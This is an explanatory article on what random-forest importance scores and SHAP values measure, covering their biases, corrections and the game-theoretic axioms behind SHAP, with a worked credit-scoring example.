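# What SHAP Values and Random-Forest Importance Can and Cannot Explain About a Model

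## Models, features and importance scores

An importance score measures how much one input matters to a machine-learning model's output. Two widely used kinds are random-forest importances and SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations). A random forest is a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, and its importances give each input one number for the model as a whole. SHAP values give each input a number for one particular prediction. People use both when a model is too complicated to read directly, for instance when a developer is looking for errors in it or a bank must tell a customer why it refused them.

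Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, proposed the random forest and, in a short section towards the end, a way to measure which inputs its accuracy depends on. He described that part as "only a beginning". The paper is now among the most cited of the century in any field, according to Pearson, Ledford, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noted that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that "even experts struggle to interpret", and offered SHAP as a single method for explaining the predictions of any of them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, in which 81% of those already using AI said they had some method for explaining their models. Feature importance (72%) and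 SHAP (64%) were the most popular. The survey relies on firms' own answers, and its "feature importance" category covers any general ranking of inputs, including rankings for models other than forests.

### From features to a decision

A trained model is a function that takes a list of values and returns a number. Each input column, such as income or age, is a feature. Training means fitting the function to past cases with known outcomes, here old loans that borrowers did or did not repay. Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* describes a school of data analysis that works this way. Its members treat the process that produces the outcome as complex and unknown, look for a function of the features that predicts the outcome, and judge that function by how well it predicts.

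Suppose that training has left a lender with the following rule, with money in thousands of pounds:

- for incomes below 40: credit score = 30 + income + 3 × years at current address − 2 × debt
- for incomes of 40 or more: credit score = 30 + income + 3 × years at current address

This model is too crude for any lender to use, but a reader can check every figure by hand. Dana, an applicant, earns £28,000, owes £4,000 and has lived at her address for one year. Her credit score is 30 + 28 + 3 − 8 = 53.

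The lender uses a threshold to turn a credit score into a decision. It lends at 60 or above, so it refuses Dana. The threshold discards information, since applicants scoring 59 and 20 get the same refusal. It also divides all possible applicants into two regions, and the border between them is the decision boundary. For people who have spent one year at their address, the boundary starts at an income of £27,000 for someone with no debt and rises by £2,000 for every £1,000 owed. It stops rising at £40,000, because the rule ignores debt from that income upwards. With £4,000 of debt, Dana would need an income of £35,000 to reach the boundary.

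### Distribution, correlation and interaction

The same function can behave very differently on different groups of people, so it matters which cases the lender sees. The data distribution describes which values occur and how often. For example, most adults are between 150 and 190 centimetres tall and very few are over two metres, but a basketball club has a different distribution of heights from the town around it. Similarly, a lender in a rich suburb and a lender in a student district could apply the same rule to very different applicants.

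Two features are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other, as with height and shoe size. Correlation makes some combinations of values rare or impossible, even when each value is ordinary by itself. A model will still return an output for these combinations. For example, a lender's model that takes age and years of employment will return a credit score for a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment.

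Two features interact when the effect of one on the model's output depends on the value of the other. A lamp lights only if it is both plugged in and switched on, so the effect of the switch depends on the plug. In the lender's rule, income and debt interact because £1,000 of debt subtracts two points when income is below £40,000 and nothing when it is above. Interaction is different from correlation, so income and debt would still interact if rich and poor applicants owed the same amounts on average. Interaction complicates any method that gives each feature one number, because the method needs a rule for dividing a joint effect, such as the lamp's light, between the features that produce it.

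### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree produces its output through a series of yes-or-no splits. The lender's tree might first split on whether income is below £40,000. Applicants who earn £40,000 or more go straight to an end point, called a leaf, and the rest go on to a split on debt and perhaps another on years at the address. The output at a leaf is the share of past borrowers there who repaid. To grow the tree, an algorithm tries many possible splits, keeps the one that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who did not, and repeats this within each branch. Trees easily capture interactions between features. In this tree, debt affects the output only for applicants who earn less than £40,000, because only their branch has a split on debt.

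A single tree is also unstable, because changing a few cases in the training data can change an early split and every split below it. Breiman's solution was to grow many trees, deliberately make them differ, and combine their outputs. For each tree, the algorithm draws a new training set at random from the original one, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. At each split, it considers only a small random subset of the features and picks the best split among them. It grows each tree to full size. The forest classifies a case by a vote among the trees and predicts a quantity, such as a price, by averaging their outputs.

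This works because the trees make different mistakes. Breiman proved an upper limit on the forest's error rate:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, meaning the average margin by which votes for the right class exceed votes for the leading wrong one, and ρ is the average correlation between trees, roughly the extent to which they get the same cases right and wrong. The limit falls as trees become stronger and less correlated. Breiman thought it was probably loose, and his experiment with weak features supports this. He generated artificial data with ten classes and 1,000 yes-or-no features, each carrying very little information. With 25 random features to choose from at each split, the average tree was wrong 60% of the time and the forest 2.8% of the time. The lowest error any method could achieve was 1.0%. Putting his measured values (s = 0.28, ρ = 0.065) into the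 formula gives a limit of about 76%, which makes it nearly useless for predicting a forest's error, though it does show what makes a forest good.

The gains were smaller on real data. On 1,000 German credit records with 24 features, the forest misclassified 24.4% of applicants, while its individual trees averaged 33.3%. Even this comparison slightly overstates the forest's advantage, because each tree was trained on only part of the data and considered only a few features at a time. A single tree grown carefully on all the data and features would probably have done better.

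A random forest is much harder to interpret than a single tree. Zhou (2026), in *Interpretability for Tree Ensembles*, illustrates this with the salaries of baseball players. One tree gives a rule that anybody can follow, predicting a high salary for a player with more than 300 career runs and more than 200 runs batted in. A forest of 500 trees predicts $842,000 without giving a reason. Breiman himself called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, is similarly hard to interpret. It was by a wide margin the most common type of model in the Bank of England survey, with 32% of all uses, which helps explain the demand for importance scores.

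### What a score describes and how analysts obtain it

A local importance score describes a single prediction, for example by showing how far Dana's debt moved her credit score. Global scores describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as how much debt matters to the lender's model across all applicants. SHAP values are local, but analysts often average their absolute values over many cases to get a global ranking. The usual random-forest scores are already global.

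Methods also differ in what they need from the model. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* separates methods that use a model's internal structure from those that only query it, by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. Impurity importance uses the internal structure. It adds up how much the splits on a feature improved the separation of the classes, so it exists only for models made of trees. Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced, only requires querying the model. An analyst shuffles one feature's values among a sample of cases, runs the model again, and compares the errors before and after. The general form of SHAP also works by querying, but a much faster version for trees uses their structure.

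Querying a model with altered inputs suits a lender that cannot inspect the model's internals. This is not unusual, since a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey came from outside suppliers. But the altered inputs may not resemble any real person. Shuffling age without changing years of employment can produce a twenty-year-old with thirty years of work, so the importance score depends partly on the model's predictions for impossible applicants.

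### Four questions about one refusal

Readers use importance scores to answer different questions, often without noticing which one they have in mind. Four are common: what the model used, what is true in the world, whom the answer holds for, and what would change the decision. In Dana's case, the answers differ.

Comparing Dana with the lender's other applicants who earn less than £40,000 shows what the model used. If those applicants on average earn £30,000, owe £5,000 and have spent six years at their address, their average credit score is 68. Dana's is 53, and the 15-point difference divides exactly among the features because the rule only adds and subtracts below £40,000. For a model of that kind, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, provided the features are independent.

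| Feature | Dana | Average applicant below £40,000 | Effect on Dana's credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £28,000 | £30,000 | −2 |
| Years at address | 1 | 6 | −15 |
| Debt | £4,000 | £5,000 | +2 |

Her short time at the address accounts for the whole gap. Her debt counts slightly in her favour, because she owes less than the others.

None of this shows that moving house causes default. Suppose that people in the lender's records who lost their jobs tended both to move and to miss payments, but the lender never recorded job loss. The model would then learn to use the address as a stand-in for it. If Dana moved to be near a secure new job, the address would be a misleading signal in her case, but its importance score would still be −15. Zhou explains to students that importance shows whether the model relies on a variable, but not whether that variable causes the outcome. Even the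 weaker claim that the address helps to predict default needs evidence about how well the model predicts, which the scores do not provide.

The −15 also depends on which applicants we compare Dana with. If we compare her only with applicants who moved a year ago, whose incomes and debts average the same £30,000 and £5,000, the effect of her address falls to zero and her credit score is exactly average. Her result also does not apply to a neighbour who earns £45,000, whose score does not depend on debt at all. If nine in ten of the lender's applicants earned that much, a global score for debt could be very low even though debt still decided the outcome for people like Dana.

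Dana needs seven more points to get from 53 to the threshold of 60. She could gain them by staying at the same address for another two years and four months or by earning another £7,000 a year. She could also pay off £3,500 of debt, which would bring her to 60 at once. Paying off debt is the practical route for most people in her position, yet debt is the only feature that her importance scores list in her favour, because they compare her with an average applicant rather than with the threshold that determines the decision. Counterfactual explanations, a separate method, identify changes to the features that would produce the desired output. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar rates them above SHAP for justifying individual decisions because they report the model's own predictions directly, whereas SHAP adds a layer of estimation.

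## How a random forest scores its features

A random forest's two global scores, impurity importance and permutation importance, can rank the same features very differently, mainly because impurity importance also assigns importance to features that predict nothing, especially those with many distinct values.

### Impurity importance

Impurity measures how mixed the classes are at a node, meaning any point in a tree that cases reach, including the leaves. For classification the usual measure is the Gini index:

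Gini = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the node's cases that belong to class j. The result is the probability that two cases drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0.5 when two classes are equally common and zero when only one class is present.

Suppose a lender grows a tree on 100 past borrowers, of whom 50 repaid and 50 defaulted, so the Gini index at the top is 0.5. The first split, on income, sends 50 borrowers each way. Among those earning £40,000 or more, 40 repaid and 10 defaulted, while among those earning less, 10 repaid and 40 defaulted. Each new node has a Gini index of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The split therefore reduces impurity by 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18, which counts toward income's importance score.

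Splits further down affect fewer borrowers, so they count for less. In a single tree, the score of a feature is

importance = Σ (cases at the node / all cases) × (decrease in impurity at the node)

with the sum running over every node that splits on the feature. Suppose that the tree next splits the 50 lower earners on debt, which separates 30 borrowers who all defaulted from 20 of whom half repaid. It then splits those 20 on income again, into two groups of ten with eight and two repayers.

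| Split | Borrowers at the node | Decrease in impurity | Weighted credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, at £40,000 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.18 to income |
| Debt, among lower earners | 50 | 0.12 | 0.06 to debt |
| Income, at £30,000, among lower earners with little debt | 20 | 0.18 | 0.036 to income |

The last split separates its borrowers as well as the first one did, but it adds only a fifth as much to its feature's score because only a fifth of the borrowers reach it. In total, income scores 0.216 and debt scores 0.06. The forest's score for each feature is the average over all its trees. Programs often rescale the scores to add up to one, which here gives income 78% and debt 22%. These percentages don't show how well the forest predicts, since they would add up to 100% even if it predicted badly. When the outcome is a number, such as a price, the calculation uses variance instead of the Gini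 index but is otherwise the same.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance compares the finished model's accuracy before and after an analyst shuffles one feature. A single shuffle can be lucky or unlucky, so she repeats it several times. This is the procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library for machine learning:

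importance = accuracy before shuffling − average accuracy after shuffling

Suppose a forest classifies 160 of 200 borrowers correctly, an accuracy of 0.80. After five shuffles of the debt column, it gets 148, 152, 150, 146 and 154 right, an average accuracy of 0.75, so debt has an importance of 0.05, the drop in accuracy. Shuffling the last digit of each borrower's phone number instead gives 161, 159, 162, 160 and 163 right, for an importance of −0.005. A slightly negative score is normal for a useless feature and comes from chance.

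A model's permutation scores can add up to more than its overall performance, so they can't be read as shares of it. In an example from scikit-learn, a model that predicts diabetes progression explains 0.356 of the variance in progression among new patients. Its four leading features (a blood measurement, body mass index, blood pressure and sex) score 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056, which add up to 0.524. The total can exceed 0.356 because shuffling a feature gives the model wrong values rather than just withholding the right ones. If the feature's effect is separate from those of the other features, shuffling shifts each prediction by the difference between two independent draws of that effect, and this difference has twice the variance of the effect.

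The analyst should use cases on which the model did not train. Breiman's original version used each tree's out-of-bag cases, which are the cases left out of that tree's training draw. According to the procedure quoted in Niyaghi's *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance* (2018), Breiman ran these cases through the tree before and after shuffling, counted the correct votes lost, and averaged over the trees. An analyst who treats the forest as one finished model must set some data aside instead. Both versions remain in use, and *Random Jump Forests* (2026) defines both for a new kind of forest.

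The choice of data matters because a forest can memorise its training cases. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* demonstrates this by adding two meaningless columns to data on Titanic passengers, a random number that is different for every passenger and a random choice among three categories. The forest classified every training passenger correctly but only 81.4% of test passengers. On the test set, both random columns had importances close to zero. On the training set, their importances were clearly higher because the forest had used them to memorise who survived.

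### Use in training and reliance in prediction

Impurity importance describes how the forest used a feature during training, while permutation importance describes how much the trained forest's predictions rely on it. The two can conflict for the same forest. On the Titanic data, impurity importance ranks the random-number column among the top features, but permutation importance on the test set ranks sex and ticket class highest and gives the random column a score near zero. The impurity score accurately describes training, since the trees did split on that column many times, but it would badly mislead a reader who wants to know what predicts survival.

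Neither score shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Debt would still score 0.06 by impurity and 0.05 by permutation if borrowers with more debt repaid more often, and a negative permutation score does not mean that a feature lowers the output. Both scores are also global, so they cannot explain why the lender refused Dana, and they can hide an interaction that matters only for some borrowers.

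### Why noise gets a positive score

A feature unrelated to the outcome should score zero, but its impurity importance is nearly always positive. This is because the algorithm measures each decrease in impurity on the same data it used to choose the split, and on that data a split can never increase impurity. Decreases that occur by chance therefore add to the score, with no increases to offset them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, consider the extreme case of a tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, although all its features are noise. The whole variance of the outcome is still attributed to those features. With the lender's 100 borrowers, their scores would add up to about 0.5, the same total as for features that predict repayment perfectly.

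Features with many values get more of this undeserved credit. A yes-or-no column offers one way to split the 100 borrowers, while a unique application number offers 99. The algorithm tries every split and keeps the best, and the best of 99 random splits usually looks better than a single one. Unordered categories are worse still, since k of them allow up to 2^(k−1) − 1 splits, which is seven for four categories and more than half a million for twenty, although a node with few cases allows only some of these.

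A many-valued feature is also available again further down the tree. After a split on a yes-or-no column, all the cases in each branch have the same value, so the column is used up. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, show what follows from this with a simple model:

outcome = X + Z + noise

If an outcome is the sum of a continuous feature X, a two-valued feature Z and noise, all independent with a variance of 1, then X and Z matter equally. But in fully grown trees, their shares of the impurity importance approach 2/3 and 1/3 as the data grow, so collecting more data does not correct the imbalance. Z is credited with its own variance in one split and can't be split again, so later splits credit X with its own variance and all of the noise. Li and Melikechi also proved that when no feature predicts anything, continuous features end up with the entire score in trees of limited depth.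 Their proofs leave out the random resampling of cases and features that a real forest uses, but their experiments with real forests show the same pattern.

### The simulations of Strobl and colleagues

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) established the problem for forests in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using simulations that later researchers still imitate. Each simulated dataset had 120 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The researchers repeated every experiment 1,000 times.

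In the first experiment, no feature was related to the outcome, yet impurity importance gave much higher scores to the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the second, only the two-category feature was informative, and impurity importance failed to identify it even when the probability of a positive outcome was 30% in one category and 70% in the other.

Permutation importance did better. Its scores for useless features averaged close to zero, but they varied much more between datasets when the feature had many categories, so a useless feature with twenty categories could come first by luck in a single analysis. The table gives the share of runs in which the informative feature had the highest permutation score. The last column gives results for a conditional inference forest, which Strobl and colleagues recommended as a remedy.

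| Probability of a positive outcome in the two categories | Ordinary forest | Conditional inference forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With the weakest signal, the ordinary forest did no better than picking one of the five features at random, which would succeed 20% of the time. According to scikit-learn's documentation, permutation importance does not have the bias towards many-valued features. The simulations support this on average, but an analyst normally has only one dataset, and the scores from a single dataset can still be misleading. Repeating the shuffles will not reveal this, because every repetition uses the same forest and cases.

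Strobl and colleagues traced part of this bias to the way a forest draws its training sets. Drawing with replacement includes some cases two or three times, which exaggerates chance patterns in the data, especially for features with many categories. Their alternative forest therefore draws 63.2% of the cases without replacement. The bias also made predictions less accurate. With the strongest signal, the ordinary forest misclassified 40.3% of new cases and the alternative 33.8%, when the lowest possible error was 30%.

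### What impurity importance estimates

Programs computed impurity importance for years before anyone could say what quantity it estimates. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, worked this out for an idealised forest with unlimited data, only categorical features, and trees that choose the feature for each split completely at random. In such a forest, irrelevant features score exactly zero. *Nonparametric Variable Screening with Optimal Decision Stumps* (2020) restates a companion result, that adding or removing irrelevant features leaves the scores of the relevant ones unchanged. These results support the idea behind the score but reveal little about forests in use, where limited data contain chance patterns and non-random splitting can favour features with many values.

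Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, analyzed a method closer to Breiman's algorithm. He assumed that the features are independent and do not interact, so the outcome is a sum of separate effects plus noise. Under these assumptions, with enough data and trees that are deep but not fully grown, a feature's impurity importance approaches the variance of its effect. If the effects are linear and every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a feature with weight a scores a²/12. A score four times as high therefore means a weight only twice as large, which is easy to overlook on a bar chart. Permutation importance, measured by squared error, approaches twice the same variance, so under these conditions both scores rank the features in the same order.

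Forests in practice often don't meet the conditions. Breiman's algorithm grows its trees to full size, and Scornet proved that the scores of a fully grown tree add up to the explained variance plus all of the noise variance. He advises against computing the scores from such trees. When features interact or are correlated, the individual scores have no single correct value, and two equally good trees can divide the total differently among the features.

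### How well the corrections work

Deep trees cause much of the problem, so the simplest correction is to stop their growth earlier. Li and colleagues proved an upper bound on the total score of noise features that is roughly proportional to the depth of the trees and inversely proportional to the minimum number of cases in a leaf. On the Titanic data, scikit-learn's developers raised that minimum from 1 to 20, and the random columns lost importance while test accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.2%. A smaller increase may not be enough. In *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, a forest with at least five cases per leaf predicts how much interest a home will attract, and a random column still outranks the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

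Another approach keeps the deep trees and computes the score on out-of-bag cases. Recalculating the Gini index on them hardly helps, because even there a split cannot increase impurity. Li and colleagues got a better score by rewriting the formula in terms of how each split changes the running prediction for a borrower. In the example above, the first split moves higher earners from 0.5 to 0.8, a change of +0.3, and lower earners from 0.5 to 0.2, a change of −0.3. The average of change × outcome, with 1 for repaid and 0 for defaulted, is (0.3 × 40 − 0.3 × 10) / 100 = 0.09. This is the decrease in variance, which for two classes is half the decrease in the Gini index. On out-of-bag cases, the same average can be zero or negative. If half of the unseen borrowers in each branch repaid, the positive and negative changes would cancel and income would score zero.

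They tested this measure on 1,000 simulated cases with 50 features, five of them relevant, and on fruit fly genomic data paired with artificial outcomes. The results below are for classification with fully grown trees. Each figure is the probability that a relevant feature outranks an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Score | Simulated data | Genomic data |
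|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Impurity recalculated on out-of-bag cases | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Averaged SHAP values | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Impurity importance corrected with shuffled features | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Rewritten formula on out-of-bag cases | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The simulation was deliberately designed to be hard for impurity importance. The relevant features always came from the ten with the fewest values, which is how the score could do much worse than guessing. Permutation importance did poorly because the forests predicted badly, so shuffling even a relevant feature reduced their accuracy only slightly. When the outcome in the genomic data was a number instead of a class, permutation importance reached 0.97, about as good as the best methods. An analyst should therefore check that a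 model predicts well before reading its permutation scores.

The correction with shuffled features comes from *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018). It uses features that carry no information to estimate how much credit a feature would get by chance, then subtracts that amount. The correction adds almost no computing time, but in this comparison it removed only part of the problem.

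Conditional inference forests change how the trees grow. At each node, the algorithm first chooses a feature using a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, then looks for the best place to split it. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) keeps these steps separate and describes this as reducing the advantage of many-valued features. However, the tests are slow, and the results on real data are mixed. Li and Melikechi ranked 425 features by how well they predict survival in 306 patients with bladder cancer. Doctors know that cancer stage is a strong predictor, but it has only three levels, while nearly all the other features are continuous measurements. The ordinary forest gave stage a median rank of 36, and the conditional inference forest did no better, at 40.5.

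Li and Melikechi's own correction raised the stage to first place. They add a tiny random number to every categorical value before training, which makes all the features continuous and gives them equally many possible splits. The original categories remain recoverable, and across 51 datasets the prediction error hardly changed. In simulations with 200 cases, independent features and linear effects, the probability of ranking a relevant feature above an irrelevant one rose from 0.80 to 0.94. They also tested the method on 1,000 German credit records, giving each of the 20 features a shuffled copy that cannot predict anything. A selection procedure meant to keep false discoveries to 10% selected 6.7 of the copies on average with ordinary impurity importance and none with the correction.

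Adding noise therefore works well for correcting rankings, but the scores remain inflated. In the model with X, Z and noise, each feature's share now approaches 1/2, although each accounts for only a third of the variance in the outcome, because the correction splits the credit for noise equally between them instead of removing it.

Analysts can also add a column of random values and distrust any feature that does not score clearly higher than it. *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy* (2026) reports each permutation score as a multiple of a noise column's score. The comparison is sensible, but the ratio can be unstable because a noise column's permutation score is close to zero and may be negative. The random column should also have as many distinct values as the feature it is used to check.

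The table suggests that switching to SHAP does not avoid the problem. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, attributes a similar bias in forests' SHAP values to the use of training cases. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) replaces each SHAP value with a range and penalizes features whose importance is unstable. This lowers the scores of uninformative features with many values, but the paper presents it only as a partial correction.

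### What software reports

In scikit-learn, a trained forest stores impurity importances, calculated on the training data, in `feature_importances_`. scikit-learn's *Feature importances with a forest of trees* warns that these scores can mislead for features with many unique values and points to permutation importance as an alternative. Permutation importance is a separate function, and the user must choose its data. The documentation recommends checking the model's accuracy on held-out data first and warns that shuffling one of several correlated features can make all of them look unimportant. NeuroData's *Oblique Random Forests*, the documentation of a related library, repeats the warning about training data for its own impurity scores.

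The standard R package, randomForest, instead reports permutation importance divided by a measure of its variation across trees by default. Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting the size of this scaled score because it depends on how many trees the user grows. Because packages have different defaults, two analysts who fit forests to the same data and report the default "variable importance" may be reporting different quantities, which is one reason to ask which method each used before comparing their rankings.

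## How SHAP values are computed and what they guarantee

SHAP values describe one prediction at a time, unlike a random forest's built-in importance scores. SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what a group earns together.

### Dividing a joint payoff

Suppose Ann would make £10 a day running a market stall alone, Ben would make £20, and together they would make £50. If Ann starts the stall and Ben joins her, she brings in £10 and he adds £40. If Ben starts, he brings in £20 and she adds £30. Each person's contribution depends on who came first, and neither order is more correct. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each person's contribution over all the orders in which they could join. Ann then gets (10 + 30) / 2 = £20 and Ben gets (40 + 20) / 2 = £30.

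In a model, the features are the players, and the payoff is the prediction for one case minus the average prediction. Unlike Ben, who can run the stall without Ann, a trained model cannot run without one of its inputs. SLDS-LMU's *Shapley Values for Local Explanations* presents this difficulty to students as the central question. To address it, SHAP needs a value function, a rule for what the model would output if only some features were known. The usual rule keeps the known features at the applicant's values, fills in the others from a set of reference cases called the background data, and averages the resulting outputs.

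Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to applicants with a high income and no past default, and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income, and half of each income group has no past default, so four background applicants, one of each kind, can represent them all. Suppose also that the applicant being scored has a high income and no past default. When only her income is known, SHAP combines it with each of the four background applicants' default records and averages the model's outputs. Two of the four outputs are 1, so the average is 0.5.

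| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| High income | 0.5 |
| No past default | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Her income raises the average output by 0.25 if it becomes known first and by 0.5 if it becomes known second. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.375. Her clean record has the same SHAP value, and the two values add up to 0.75, the difference between her score of 1 and the average of 0.25.

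With more features the number of orders grows quickly, and it is easier to group them by which features come before the one in question. This gives Shapley's formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, d is the number of features, and S is a coalition, a set of features that does not include i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The value function v gives the average output when the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that average when i is also known. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Of the d! possible orders, |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! have the members of S first, then i, then the rest. With three features, this probability is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set containing one other feature, and 1/3 for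 the set containing both.

### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Averaging over orders is only one of many ways to divide a payoff. Shapley justified it by listing properties that a division should have, known as axioms, and proving that no other division has all of them. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the four usual ones, which for SHAP values come to the following:

- Efficiency: the values of all the features add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
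- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Additivity lets an analyst compute SHAP values for a random forest by averaging the values for its individual trees. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) makes the same point about ensembles in general.

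*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof of uniqueness, which the lending example can illustrate. Any payoff is a sum of simple pieces, each of which contributes a fixed amount once a particular group of features is known. The applicant's 0.75 consists of 0.25 for knowing her income, 0.25 for knowing her default record, and a further 0.25 for knowing both. Within each piece, the null player axiom gives nothing to features outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency require the features inside it to share the amount equally. Additivity requires each feature's total to be the sum of its shares, so the only value for income that satisfies the axioms is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375.

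The theorem fixes how to divide the payoff once we have a value function, but it leaves the choice of value function open. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference case has zero for both inputs, Shapley's formula gives each a value of 1/2. If the reference case is 1 and 0, the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers satisfy all four axioms. Similarly, marginal SHAP fills in unknown features regardless of the known ones, while conditional SHAP fills them in consistently with the known ones, so the two methods give different values when features are correlated. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) traces the problem to there being two functions, the model and the value function. The axioms constrain only the value function, but readers naturally take them as guarantees about the model.

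### Consistency and a mistake in the original theorem

Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a different list of properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness means that features absent from the input get a value of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's SHAP value does not fall.

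Several older scores lack consistency. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) compare two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. Model A gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to all others. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for any patient with a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Cough matters more in Model B, yet two of the three scores below are lower for cough in Model B than in Model A.

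| Score for cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, for a patient with both symptoms | 30 | 35 |
| Change in average output at the split on cough, for the same patient | 40 | 25 |
| Impurity importance | 800 | 625 |

The reason is that Model A splits on fever first and Model B on cough first. When the symptoms matter mainly in combination, as they do here, the later split gets more of the credit. SHAP values avoid this because they average over both orders, whichever one the tree uses.

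Lundberg and Lee wrote that only Shapley's formula has their three properties, and that symmetry follows from consistency. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proved that symmetry does not follow. His counterexample, a method that always adds the features in one fixed order, has all three properties but violates symmetry. In the lending example, always adding income first would give income 0.25 and the default record 0.5, although the two are interchangeable. He also proved a corrected theorem, in which symmetry is a separate requirement and some definitions are stricter. The correction does not change the SHAP values that software computes in ordinary use, but it means that symmetry must be justified separately. Sarpong and Commey's survey repeats the faulty version of the theorem.

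### Is a fair division a good explanation?

The case for SHAP as an explanation, rather than just a calculation, has four premises:

1. The difference between a prediction and the average prediction is a payoff that the features produce jointly.
2. A fair division of a joint payoff satisfies the axioms.
3. Only Shapley's formula satisfies them.
4. A fair division of the prediction is a good explanation of it.

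Shapley's theorem proves that his formula is the only one that satisfies his axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) disputes most of the other claims made for SHAP values.

Kumar and colleagues object on mathematical grounds to additivity. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called this axiom "mathematically convenient" but harder to justify than the others, because the sum of two unrelated games has little meaning. Without additivity, credit could be divided in other ways, such as equally among all features that make any difference. Kumar and colleagues concede that equal shares would be useless for a model that only adds and subtracts. For Dana, the refused applicant whose credit score was 15 points below average, they would give −5 each to income, address and debt, even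 though her short time at the address explains the entire gap. But they argue that SHAP is just as uninformative for models that multiply. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with an average of zero, and an applicant's values are 10, 1 and 0.1. The prediction is 1. Whenever any feature is unknown, the average output is zero, so each feature gets 1/3, regardless of its size.

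A 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, which van Batenburg uses in his proof, is a good reply to the objection about additivity. Young showed that Shapley's formula is also the only division that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity (the game-theoretic form of consistency). Anyone who wants a different division must therefore give up one of these three, and consistency is much harder to reject than additivity. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) also showed that the axioms need only apply to games built from the game in question and its subgames, so the proof does not depend on adding up unrelated games.

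But neither theorem helps with the multiplying model. The three features are interchangeable in its value function, so symmetry and efficiency alone produce the equal shares, without additivity. Equal shares make sense if the question is how necessary each feature is, because replacing any one with its average of zero would reduce the prediction from 1 to 0, but they don't show which feature is unusually large.

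Lundberg and colleagues offer a partial remedy, SHAP interaction values, which separate the joint effect of each pair of features from their individual effects. In the lending example, they assign 0.25 to income, 0.25 to the default record and 0.25 to the combination, which is more informative than assigning 0.375 to each feature. They work less well for the three multiplied features, where each feature gets an individual effect of −1/6 even though none of them changes the average output by itself. This happens because the method has no separate term for an effect that needs all three features.

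The other objection concerns the payoff analogy. Ann and Ben want to know what each of them should be paid, and £20 is a usable answer, but the applicant wants to know why she got her score. Kumar and colleagues cite research finding that when people explain things to each other, they usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP explains why the score was 1 rather than 0.25, but no applicant can score 0.25, since the model only gives zeros and ones. People also select the contrasts that matter to them, while SHAP averages over all of them. *Feature Importance* (2023) similarly questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. It is exactly defined as an average of changes in output, but often no single change has that size. In the lending example, income has a Shapley value of 0.375, but learning the applicant's income moves the average output by either 0.25 or 0.5.

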